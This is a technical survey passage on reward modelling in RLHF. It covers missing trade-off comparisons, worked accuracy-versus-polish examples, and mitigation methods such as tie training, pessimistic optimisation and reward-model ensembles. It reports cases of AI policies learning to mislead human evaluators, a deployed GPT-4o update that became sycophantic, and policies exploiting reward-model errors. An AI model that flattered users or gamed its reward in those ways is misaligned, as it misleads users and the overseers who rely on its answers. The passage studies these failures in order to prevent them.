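*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that policies trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also tried a perfect reward, which rewarded only correct answers in question answering and only programs that passed every test in programming. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure".

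The two experiments separate correctness from persuasiveness in both directions, as the plain true answer and the polished false one do. But the evaluators approved of wrong answers, so the evidence suggests faulty judgement more than missing data.

The same distinction applies to a well-known failure in a deployed product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published in May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

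Badly weighted reward signals can favour flattery even when no comparison is missing. Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.25 for each unit of flattery and the new one adds 1. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two, flattery raises the combined reward once the new reward's share exceeds 20%.

OpenAI's usual checks did not reveal the problem either. Offline evaluations and tests with a small number of users looked good, and the company had no test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A missing comparison may still have contributed, for example if the data behind the primary reward rarely compared a flattering wrong answer with a blunt correct one. OpenAI did not publish those data, so its account neither confirms this nor rules it out.

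## Collecting and constructing comparisons that reveal the trade-off

When the comparisons lack a trade-off, the most direct remedy is to have people judge it. In the running example, a developer would show raters a plain true answer and a polished false one to the same prompt and record which they choose. The difference vector is (1, −1), and 82% of people choose the true answer, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5. Together with the original comparisons, this gives two equations:

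$$w_a + w_p = 1, \qquad w_a - w_p = 1.5$$

The only solution is 1.25 for accuracy and −0.25 for polish, which are the true weights. One new kind of pair is enough because the example has only one undetermined direction.

Gradient descent can now reach this solution too. The reward model trained on the original pairs predicted that 31% of people would choose the true answer. Since 82% do, the first step on a new pair changes the feature weights by $0.51\,\eta\,(1,-3)$, which raises the accuracy weight and lowers the polish weight. Training on the original pairs could change the weights only along (1, 3). With both directions available, the starting weights and the scale of the features still affect how long training takes, but they no longer affect the final weights.

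With about a hundred labels, the trade-off gap in this two-weight model has a standard error of 0.26. A real reward model may memorise a few new pairs as exceptions, which the models of Verhoeven and colleagues seem to have done. The new pairs should therefore cover many prompts and many kinds of mistake.

### A precedent from travel surveys

Economists faced the same problem when estimating how much people would pay to save travel time. They used discrete-choice models, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. These models score each option by a weighted sum of its attributes. With two options and the usual assumption about random variation, the choice probability follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

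Researchers often could not separate the effects of time and money in data on real trips, because longer trips tend to cost more. If every extra ten minutes adds a dollar to the price, people's choices show only how much they dislike the two together, and any division of that dislike between time and money fits the data equally well.

Researchers responded with surveys that offer invented trips, such as 40 minutes for $3 or 30 minutes for $5. If people split evenly between these two, saving ten minutes is worth $2 to them, or $12 an hour. Survey designers vary time and cost separately and usually leave out questions in which one trip is both faster and cheaper, since almost everyone picks that trip.

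People answering these surveys don't have to pay the fare they choose, so their answers may not match real behaviour. Researchers therefore often combine surveys with data on real trips, using the surveys to estimate the relative weight of time and cost and the real trips to set the overall scale. Raters of chatbot responses are in a slightly better position because they read the actual texts. But they rarely act on an answer, so they may mind a false claim less than someone who will act on it.

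### Choosing the most informative pairs

Some trade-off comparisons tell a developer more than others. If a pair has difference vector $d$ and people choose the first response with probability $p$, one label contributes the information

$$p(1-p)\, d\, d^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when people split evenly, while $d\,d^\top$ grows with the size of the difference. These pull against each other, because a larger difference usually makes the choice more obvious. For pairs that set accuracy against an equal amount of polish, the best compromise in the running example is a difference of about 1.6 units:

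| Difference vector | People who choose the true answer | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.25 in the trade-off gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | 68% | 290 |
| (1, −1) | 82% | 110 |
| (1.6, −1.6) | 92% | 80 |
| (3, −3) | 99% | 160 |

Rater errors also distort estimates from very obvious pairs more than estimates from subtler ones. If raters press the wrong button 2% of the time, the (3, −3) pairs give an estimated gap of 1.15 per unit instead of 1.5, while the (1, −1) pairs still give 1.42.

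The developer needs some idea of the weights to choose the best pairs, so the usual approach is to start with a guess and update it as labels arrive. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues note that active methods for preference data usually aim to save on labelling, reduce uncertainty, improve exploration or filter out difficult examples. None of these aims guarantees that a method will find a missing trade-off.

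A common rule is to label the pairs on which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. In the running example, this rule might pick a pair with difference vector (0.1, 0.1), for which the model predicts 52%. That prediction is already correct, and more such labels would not help separate accuracy from polish.

A better rule compares several reward models that all fit the existing data and selects pairs on which they disagree. Suppose one model predicts that 82% of people will choose the plain true answer, another predicts 31%, and the developer considers both models equally likely to be right. A single label on that pair provides about 0.2 bits of information about which model is right. A label on an ordinary training pair provides none, because both models predict the same rate. This works only if the models disagree, and models that all start near zero may not disagree. Some of the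 candidate pairs must also contain the trade-off, and if none do, someone has to write pairs that do.

### Comparisons from the current policy

Training the policy can produce the missing pairs. In online collection, people compare responses from the latest policy, and the developer retrains the reward model on their labels before training the policy further. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, the pairs people compare will include responses that expose it.

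Suppose accuracy and polish vary independently in the policy's responses. With learned rewards of 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for polish, five units of optimisation raise average accuracy by 0.5 and average polish by 4.5. The reward model scores a typical new response 4.1 higher than a typical old one and predicts that 98% of people will prefer it. But its true reward is 0.5 lower, and only 38% prefer it. The labels therefore add the equation $0.5\,w_a + 4.5\,w_p = -0.5$. Combined with $w_a + w_p = 1$, this gives the true weights without anyone having to suspect polish in advance.

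The choice of pairs still matters. After heavy optimisation, two responses from the same policy may both be highly polished, so comparing them reveals little about polish. Comparing new responses with old ones preserves the difference in polish.

Online collection stops working when raters cannot see the relevant difference between answers. In the earlier example, 70% of raters who cannot check facts choose the polished false answer, and the mistaken reward model predicts 69%. Their labels nearly match this prediction, so retraining on these pairs barely changes the weights. Over time, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that raters miss, because retraining removes those they catch.

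New responses also don't help if people judge them by the old instructions. The later batches of HH-RLHF included responses from improved policies, but workers still judged them on one objective at a time. In the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, 50 rounds of new comparisons did not fix the policy, even though a formula supplied the labels.

### Neutral pairs across prompts

Human labels are slow and expensive, so several groups construct comparisons from existing data and assign the labels themselves. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem in the running example, with an artefact such as length or formatting in place of polish.

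Their method uses the fact that a response's quality depends on the prompt, while its length and formatting do not. They take a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and borrow the responses to two other prompts, drawn at random. The prompt now has six responses, which form fifteen pairs:

- One pair is the original comparison, which keeps its label.
- Eight pairs set one of the prompt's own responses against a borrowed one. The prompt's own response wins, even if it is the one that raters rejected.
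- Six pairs set two borrowed responses against each other. These are ties, because neither response answers the question.

Two borrowed responses may differ in polish, but both are useless as answers to the new question. In the running example's terms, their difference vector is (0, 1), and the tie adds the equation $w_p = 0$.

Liu and colleagues tested the method, which needs no new human labels, on a pairwise reward model built from Google's language model Gemma-2-9b-it. A pairwise model reads both responses together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each one separately. The method raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of labelled comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning, from 80.6% to 84.2%. They also used the standard and the improved model to train DPO policies. The policy trained with the improved model scored 8.31 out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn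 questions, compared with 7.27 for the other policy. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5%.

However, the constructed pairs teach relevance but not accuracy, because a polished false answer is still on topic and only the original pairs compare two on-topic answers. A network could also learn to ignore polish in off-topic answers while still rewarding it in relevant ones, as the sorting model used one rule for ordinary prompts and another for red-teaming prompts. The improved benchmark results suggest that at least some of what the network learns from the constructed pairs also applies when it compares relevant answers.

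### Rewrites that change one quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs that differ in quality itself. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to improve or damage one of these attributes, with as few other changes as possible. The better version wins.
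3. The researchers place both the original and the rewritten pairs under unrelated questions and label them as ties.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep those on which it is wrong or unsure.

The third step deals with side effects of the second. Adding facts to an answer usually makes it longer, so the better version tends to be the longer one. The third step pairs the same two versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, even though they still differ in length.

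Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, using three base models, and compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM. These are the RewardBench results for ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models built from Gemma-2-9B-IT:

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Chat-Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
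| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome had the best average for every base model, for both Bradley-Terry and pairwise models. Its biggest gains over RRM were on safety. But RRM outperformed Crome in three of the six settings on Chat-Hard, which contains subtle and deceptive alternatives and is probably the category closest to comparing a plain true answer with a polished false one.

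The ties contributed to these gains, since models trained on the quality rewrites alone did worse than every version that included ties. Off-topic ties gave the best RewardBench results. Ties made by rewriting a rejected answer until its content matched the chosen one did best on reWordBench, which checks whether a model's rankings survive changes such as paraphrasing. The method does not seem to depend on one particular rewriter, since using a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, still gave an average about 2.6 points above RRM.

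Crome labels a rewritten pair by rule, so the better version always wins, and the label doesn't reflect how many people would prefer it. This can distort the size of a trade-off. In the running example, suppose training uses equal numbers of ordinary (1, 1) pairs, pairs that differ only in accuracy, and ties that differ only in polish. People would choose the more accurate response in 78% of the accuracy pairs, but the rule makes it win every time. Training then gives weights of about 2.1 on accuracy and −0.44 on polish. The reward model still scores the right answer higher, but the trade-off gap is 2.5 when it should be 1.5.

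### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

DynaCF, by a different Liu and colleagues, uses rewrites only to decide how much each existing comparison should count. Before training, simple rules strip formatting, padding and stock phrases from the chosen response, and a check on mathematics and code ensures that details such as numbers survive. During training, the current reward model compares each version with the rejected response. If $s$ is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty when the winner changes, the comparison's weight is

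$$\max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

In an ordinary training pair from the running example, removing one unit of polish from the chosen response lowers the learned gap from 1 to 0.1. This makes $s$ equal to 0.9, so the pair's weight falls to 0.1. A plain true answer that beat a polished false one has no polish to remove, so that pair keeps its full weight. If there is one such trade-off pair for every 199 ordinary ones, the weighting lowers the effective ratio of ordinary to trade-off pairs from 199:1 to about 20:1. But if the data contain no trade-off pairs, every comparison gives the same equation, whatever its weight.

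The researchers trained on human preferences from HelpSteer3, a public dataset. On the Hard pairs of *RM-Bench*, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, DynaCF raised the accuracy of the model built from Qwen3-8B from 49.8% to 54.4%, a smaller gain than for Qwen3-4B. The weights needed constant updating. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, the Qwen3-4B model scored 38.5%, below the 41.3% it reached with ordinary training. An untrained reward model does not yet rely on surface features, so its scores cannot show which comparisons will encourage that reliance.

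### Searching for wrongly scored responses

The reward model's own scores can also guide a search for missing pairs. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which uses one language model to write responses people prefer and another, trained on reversed labels, to write responses people reject.

The first language model writes a response token by token. At each step, the search picks only from the language model's most probable next tokens and favours those that lower the reward model's score, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. This should produce a good response with a low score, such as a plain true answer in the running example. With the second language model, the search favours tokens that raise the score, which should produce a bad response with a high score, such as a polished false answer.

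Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training comparisons with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests are the most influential. They kept the new responses that reversed the reward model's ranking, paired them with the original responses, labeled the pairs correctly, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They used 42,537 comparisons from HH-RLHF and 75,077 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with Mistral 7B as the base model.

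For comparison, the researchers looked for errors by editing responses at random and by asking a language model to vary particular attributes. These methods found bad responses with high scores but struggled to find good responses with low ones. To test the retrained models, the researchers padded responses and repeated harmful words, misspelled them or put them in capitals. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less after retraining, although capitals reduced it slightly more. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, these differences could be due to chance.

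REFORM takes a response's label from the language model that wrote it. If that model has learned to write polished false answers, REFORM will label some of them as good. The search may also introduce real mistakes, because a token may lower the score for a good reason. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that developers could send the responses to human raters, who would then judge the pairs the search chose.

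### Ties between equally good responses

In tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose alongside their theorem on spurious weights, the developer finds two equally good responses that differ in spurious attributes, picks the winner at random, and adds the pair to the ordinary comparisons. The developer doesn't have to judge which response is better, and the loss function stays the same.

If the reward model's gap on a tie is $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

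$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tie is 0.69 when the two responses' scores are equal and 0.81 when they differ by 1. Training therefore shrinks the gap between the scores, but only by changing the weights on attributes in which the responses differ. If the responses are equally accurate, the tie does not directly change the accuracy weight.

The effect grows with the share of ties and with how much the spurious attributes vary in them. Moya and colleagues derive an upper bound on the spurious weights that remain, using their small-gap approximation and assuming that the spurious attributes vary equally and are uncorrelated. If 30% of the data are ties and the spurious attributes vary five times as much in them as in ordinary pairs, at most 32% of the original spurious weight remains.

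In the hotel experiment, each hotel's value depended on attributes such as price, distance and star rating. Building age, lobby size and other irrelevant details correlated with value in the training data. For the ties, the researchers chose hotels of nearly equal value that differed as much as possible in the irrelevant details.

| Correlation in the test data | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
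| Same as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Suppressed | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

Having more data does not seem to fully explain the improvement, because the same number of ties with less contrast in the irrelevant details raised accuracy under reversed correlations to only 77%. The model trained with ties did better when the correlations were reversed than when they were absent, even though a model that ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well in both cases. The test sets may differ in difficulty. In the neural-network experiment with the precise shortcut, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

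### Selecting ties

A tie on which the reward model already gives both responses the same score has nothing to correct. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that, for a log-linear policy, the push from a tie is proportional to

$$\tanh(m/2)\, d_s$$

where $d_s$ is the difference in spurious attributes. The push is zero when $m$ is zero and levels off when $m$ is large. The researchers' more exact method estimates how much each tie would reduce the policy's reliance on spurious attributes, after allowing for how the other weights would adjust. Their cheaper method trains a model on the ordinary comparisons, computes its gap on every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest gaps in either direction.

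They tested the cheaper method on a new version of the hotel task and on a task about safe responses. In the second task, the safe response is always the better one and usually has more emojis in training but fewer in the test. The ties pair a safe response with a copy that has no emojis. With 500 ties, the results under reversed correlations were:

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest gaps |
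|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool, at which point both methods use the same ties. The more exact method did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis, so its extra computation brought no clear benefit.

The ties in these tasks are reliable because the researchers made them by altering only details they had defined as irrelevant. With natural data, a large gap could mean that one response really is better, so choosing the largest gaps would favour pairs wrongly treated as ties.

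### What a tie assumes

Labeling two answers a tie when they are equally accurate but differ in polish trains the reward model as if people were indifferent to polish, which they aren't in the running example. The tie adds the constraint $w_p = 0$, so the weights become 1 for accuracy and 0 for polish, and the plain true answer leads by 1.0 instead of 1.5. That is much better than trailing by 0.8, but the result comes from the developer's assumption that polish doesn't matter. If people's true weights were 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for polish, which fit the same training pairs, most people would choose the polished false answer, but the ties would still put the plain true one ahead by 1.0.

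The result depends on what the two responses have in common and on who decides that they are equal:

| Pair added to the original comparisons | Difference vector | Share of labels for the first response | Learned weights | Trade-off gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge plain true against polished false | (1, −1) | 82% | 1.25, −0.25 | 1.5 |
| People judge two equally accurate responses | (0, 1) | 44% | 1.25, −0.25 | 1.5 |
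| Developer declares equally accurate responses a tie | (0, 1) | 50% | 1, 0 | 1.0 |
| People find two responses equally good overall | (1, 5) | 50% | 1.25, −0.25 | 1.5 |
| Judges mistakenly call true and false answers equal | (1, −1) | 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The fourth row is a tie because one unit of accuracy and five units of polish are both worth 1.25. Like the evenly split choice between two train journeys, it reveals the exchange rate between the attributes. Near-ties like those that Bai and colleagues discarded could supply such pairs in other datasets. The second row also gives the right answer, but it takes about 260 labels to distinguish its 44% from 50%. A developer who is confident that an attribute should not matter may reasonably choose not to collect those labels. But helpfulness and harmlessness both matter, so treating either as irrelevant would defeat the purpose.

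The main objection to tie training, illustrated in the last row, is that someone must already be able to recognise equal quality. If polish misleads the people who choose the ties, training on those ties will preserve its influence on the reward model's scores. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that constructing ties systematically at scale is an open problem.

The method's developers reply that ties are meant to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson from correct comparisons, not to correct judges' mistakes. Ties can still help when careful judgement is available but expensive. If careful judges select pairs that they consider equal, labelling those pairs at random reduces the weight the model gives to whatever impresses only hasty judges. Errors that the careful judges share will remain.

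The developers also see an advantage in using ties. Direct trade-off comparisons can be constructed only for attributes that someone can name and measure, but a varied set of ties may reduce the weight on attributes nobody has thought of, provided that some of the pairs differ in them. Ties also stop reducing a weight once it reaches zero, whereas too many pairs in which the less polished answer always wins can make a reward model penalise polish. In the running example, people do mildly dislike polish, and developers can learn how much only from those people's judgements.

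## Optimising while a trade-off remains unknown

Developers sometimes have to train a policy without the missing comparisons, either because nobody can collect them or because nobody has noticed they are missing. In the running example, the available data show only that the weights on accuracy and polish add up to 1. A developer can refuse to act on the unknown part, try to measure how much is unknown, set the trade-off by hand, or build a reward model meant to ignore attributes like polish.

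### Optimising the lowest plausible reward

Pessimism means scoring a change by the lowest reward it gets under any weights that fit the comparisons. The weights need limits, because otherwise the lowest reward of any exchange would be minus infinity. Assume both weights lie between −2 and 3. The table compares this lowest reward with the reward under the weights gradient descent found, which were 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for polish.

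| Change in accuracy | Change in polish | Learned reward | Lowest reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +1 | +0.8 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.1 | −2 | 1.25 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.9 | −2 | −0.25 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.8 | −5 | −1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.8 | −5 | 1.5 |

The lowest reward is positive only when accuracy and polish rise by similar amounts. For each unit of accuracy gained, a response must gain between two-thirds and one and a half units of polish. Pessimism therefore blocks trading accuracy for polish, a trade the learned reward encourages. It also blocks trading polish for accuracy, and even gaining accuracy while polish stays the same.

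Extra assumptions rule out some weights and so permit more optimisation. If the developer assumes that accuracy never lowers the reward, the lowest possible value of one more unit of accuracy rises from −2 to 0. But trading a unit of polish for one of accuracy has a positive lowest value only if the developer assumes that accuracy is worth more than polish, which is the point in question.

Zhu and colleagues turned pessimism into an algorithm for linear rewards. It chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

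$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat w \cdot (\bar a_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\|\bar a_\pi - v\|_{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}}$$

Here $\bar a_\pi$ is the average of the attributes in the policy's responses, $v$ is a reference vector, and $f$ is the radius of a region around the learned weights that contains the true weights with high probability. The first term is the ordinary estimate of the reward, and the second is a penalty that grows with the coverage norm. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $f = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the estimated reward for a joint gain of one unit from 1 to 0.94, and the estimated reward for trading a unit of accuracy for a unit of polish from 0.8 to −0.6.

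They proved that this policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most the best policy's coverage norm times a term that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The same result holds if any other policy replaces the best one, with that policy's norm in the bound. In the running example, the best policy gains accuracy and loses polish, so its norm is very large and the bound guarantees almost nothing about the shortfall. The bound is useful for comparisons with policies that raise both accuracy and polish.

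Pessimism can also help when the data do cover the best option. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which the ordinary method of choosing the response with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

### What caution costs a policy

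Return to the policy whose accuracy and polish each vary with a variance of 1, and use the reference policy's average as $v$. With a KL penalty, the pessimistic policy turns out to be the ordinary optimum for whichever fitting weights offer the least to gain. In this case those are 0.5 and 0.5, so average accuracy and average polish rise by the same amount. For one unit of optimisation, the true reward changes as follows:

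| Correlation of accuracy and polish in the policy's responses | Learned weights | Pessimism | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.78 | +0.90 | +1.13 |
| 0 | −0.10 | +0.50 | +1.63 |
| −0.5 | −0.65 | +0.25 | +1.94 |

Pessimism always improves the policy here, but its gain shrinks as the attributes begin to compete, which is when knowing the true weights would help most. It also prevents the decline that occurred when accuracy reached a ceiling. At that ceiling, the lowest reward falls by 2 for each additional unit of polish, so polish stops rising too.

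A pessimistic policy does not correct errors that the reference policy already makes. If the reference policy writes polished false answers where it could have written plain true ones, replacing them would trade polish for truth, and a pessimistic policy avoids trade-offs whose value is unknown.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not work directly for neural networks. They suggest several approximations and argue that their theory justifies the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. But that penalty is a crude substitute, because it restrains changes that improve both accuracy and polish as well as changes that trade one for the other.

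### Ensembles that agree on a mistake

A neural network has too many parameters for anyone to search all the values that fit the comparisons. A developer can instead train an ensemble, which is a small set of reward models trained on the same data, and lower the reward wherever the models disagree, for example by using the lowest of their scores.

Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models works only if something makes the members differ. In the running example, if they all start from zero with the same features, they reach the same wrong weights, so their scores agree and using the lowest one changes nothing.

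Random starting weights can make the reward models in an ensemble disagree. The table describes ensembles of five, with polish at three times the scale of accuracy. Every member fits the training pairs perfectly.

| Standard deviation of the starting weights | Spread of the trade-off gap across members | Chance that one member puts the polished false answer first | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|---|
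| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 80% | 33% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 66% | 13% |

Using the lowest score in the ensemble protects the policy only if at least one member ranks the plain true answer first. How often that happens depends on the standard deviation the developer chose, since the comparisons are the same in every row. Averaging the members' scores makes the error more consistent because it reduces the random differences that sometimes produced the right ranking. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of five members ranks the polished false answer first in 97% of ensembles.

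Developers can preserve these differences on purpose. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, describes ensembles whose training loss keeps each member's weights near their own random initial values. The more common penalty on large weights pulls every member's weights towards zero, which would erase the disagreement in the running example.

A bolder approach is to train two reward models that both fit the comparisons but disagree as much as possible about a set of unlabelled responses. With weights limited to between −2 and 3, one model would end at 3 for accuracy and −2 for polish, and the other at −2 for accuracy and 3 for polish. Valuing each change by the lower of the two rewards would reproduce the pessimistic calculation exactly. This needs no new labels, but some of the unlabelled responses must differ in accuracy without differing equally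 in polish, because otherwise training can't make the models disagree.

### Sharing a pretrained model

Most ensembles start from a single pretrained language model, so their members share its features. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each pretrained model into five reward models, each with a different seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, with nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons.

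The reward models disagreed once a policy had optimised against one of them. When one model picked the best of several responses, others trained from the same pretrained copy also scored its choice highly, but models trained from other copies scored it much lower. In both summarisation and dialogue, two models from different copies chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

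Ensembles of five reward models reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n selection for summaries and measured how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy. With the largest models, it won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The summaries were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may share some errors with the reward models being tested. Ensembles also scored higher when a separate language model judged the summaries, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation.

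Using the lowest score did worse than the other ways of combining scores, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it. This is what we would expect if errors varied randomly between ensemble members, because averaging cancels such errors.

Some failures persisted because all the reward models in the ensemble made the same errors. In the dialogue comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning, lists appeared in roughly half the outputs of the policy trained on the ensemble, and in a similar share for policies trained on three of its individual members. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for factual errors.

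Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but far from the training data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This could happen even with members from different pretraining runs if they have similar features. In the running example, members with polish at two, three and four times the scale of accuracy put the polished false answer ahead by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.88. These gaps differ a little, but they all favour the wrong answer, and the correct gap of 1.5 in the other direction is far outside their range.

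### Newer ways to measure uncertainty

More recent work has improved how developers turn disagreement into a reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution. They imagine an adversary who shifts this distribution towards low rewards but pays a KL penalty for doing so. The resulting pessimistic reward is

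$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The formula gives the average of the members' scores when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, a rule earlier researchers had used with a hand-tuned penalty.

In the ensemble with a starting standard deviation of 0.5, exchanging a unit of accuracy for a unit of polish has a mean reward of 0.8 and a variance of 0.9, so at $\beta = 0.1$ its pessimistic reward is 0.8 − 4.5 = −3.7. If the members start at zero instead, the variance is zero and the pessimistic reward is 0.8 for any $\beta$. Hahami and colleagues make the general point that the pessimistic reward is only as informative as the distribution behind it.

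With five ensemble members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Lowering the reward of uncertain responses is also a choice to be cautious, which uncertainty alone does not require. A related derivation with no adversary gives $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$, which raises the reward of uncertain responses.

*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small trainable additions throughout a language model, resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles of linear heads. This makes sense because adapters can change the model's features, while linear heads on a shared model can only weigh the same features differently.

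In *RewardUQ*'s tests, a model's size and initialisation mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and the results suggest that models already tuned for reward modelling would have worked better. Starting from a tuned model may conflict with the need for diversity, because ensemble members that all start from the same reward model will probably inherit its mistakes.

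### Separate scores and a stated exchange rate

Instead of inferring the trade-off, a developer can train one model for each attribute and decide how to combine the scores. For helpfulness and harmlessness, this usually means a reward model for help and a cost model for harm. The policy maximises average help while keeping average harm below a limit $c$. Training does this by optimising

$$\text{help} - \mu\,(\text{harm} - c)$$

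and raising the price $\mu$ for as long as harm exceeds the limit.

The answers about the locked door show how a limit on average harm determines the penalty for each unit of harm. The full answer has 3 units of help and 1 of harm, and the partial answer has 2 and 0.25, so the full answer scores higher if the penalty is below 1.33 units of help. If the developer limits average harm to 0.5, the best policy gives the full answer a third of the time and the partial answer otherwise, and the penalty settles at 1.33.

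The exchange rate is now a decision that other people can inspect and dispute, whereas in a single reward model it is implicit in the weights. But the comparisons still provide no evidence about the right limit. They do not even establish what a limit of 0.5 means, because they determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. The developer also needs some absolute judgements, such as whether a given response is acceptable.

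Each score must also measure its own attribute. Suppose that raters in the running example judge accuracy and polish separately, on the original responses. For each question, they choose the better response according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a gap of 1 per unit. Because the attributes always differ by the same amount, the two sets of labels have identical choice rates. Gradient descent from zero then produces two identical heads:

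$$\text{accuracy score} = \text{polish score} = 0.1 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.9 \times \text{polish}$$

A developer who knows the true weights and combines these scores as 1.25 times the first minus 0.25 times the second gets a reward of 0.1 per unit of accuracy and 0.9 per unit of polish. This is the same reward the single model had learned, so the polished false answer still leads by 0.8. Stating the right exchange rate made no difference because neither score measures what its name suggests.

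ODIN, a method from 2024, trains one head to correlate with length and another to predict quality without correlating with length, then optimises the policy only against the second. This works if length and quality vary separately in the comparisons. If longer answers always contain proportionally more facts, a score that does not correlate with length cannot correlate with the number of facts either.

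A language model can supply the separate scores without any preference training. In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) have a language model write criteria for each prompt, such as logical coherence or depth, then score the response on each criterion and add up the weighted scores. They report a 2.1% improvement on RewardBench over earlier methods that also used no task-specific training. The trade-off then depends on the weights and on the language model, which may give an answer a higher accuracy score because it is polished.

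Gupta and colleagues prove that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible reward is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of those criteria. They take this as a reason to generate new criteria for each prompt. But the combined score from generated criteria is still one function of the prompt and response, so some possible reward is uncorrelated with it too. The theorem better supports checking any list of criteria against people's judgements.

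### Naming the shortcuts in advance

Other methods are designed to stop a reward model from using attributes that should not matter. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces one called PRISM, unrelated to the dataset of that name. The developer first lists possible shortcuts and measures each one in every response. In the paper's experiments, simple rules measured length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rated qualities such as sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The last two are odd choices, since people presumably want both.

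PRISM changes the training loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 R$$

where $\Delta r$ is the score gap in a pair. $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut measurements and close to 0 when they differ greatly, so pairs without an obvious shortcut count for more. $R$ penalises correlation between the scores and each shortcut across a batch of responses. Because $\lambda_1$ never exceeded 0.1, $K$ can raise a pair's influence by at most about 10%, and most of the effect probably comes from $R$.

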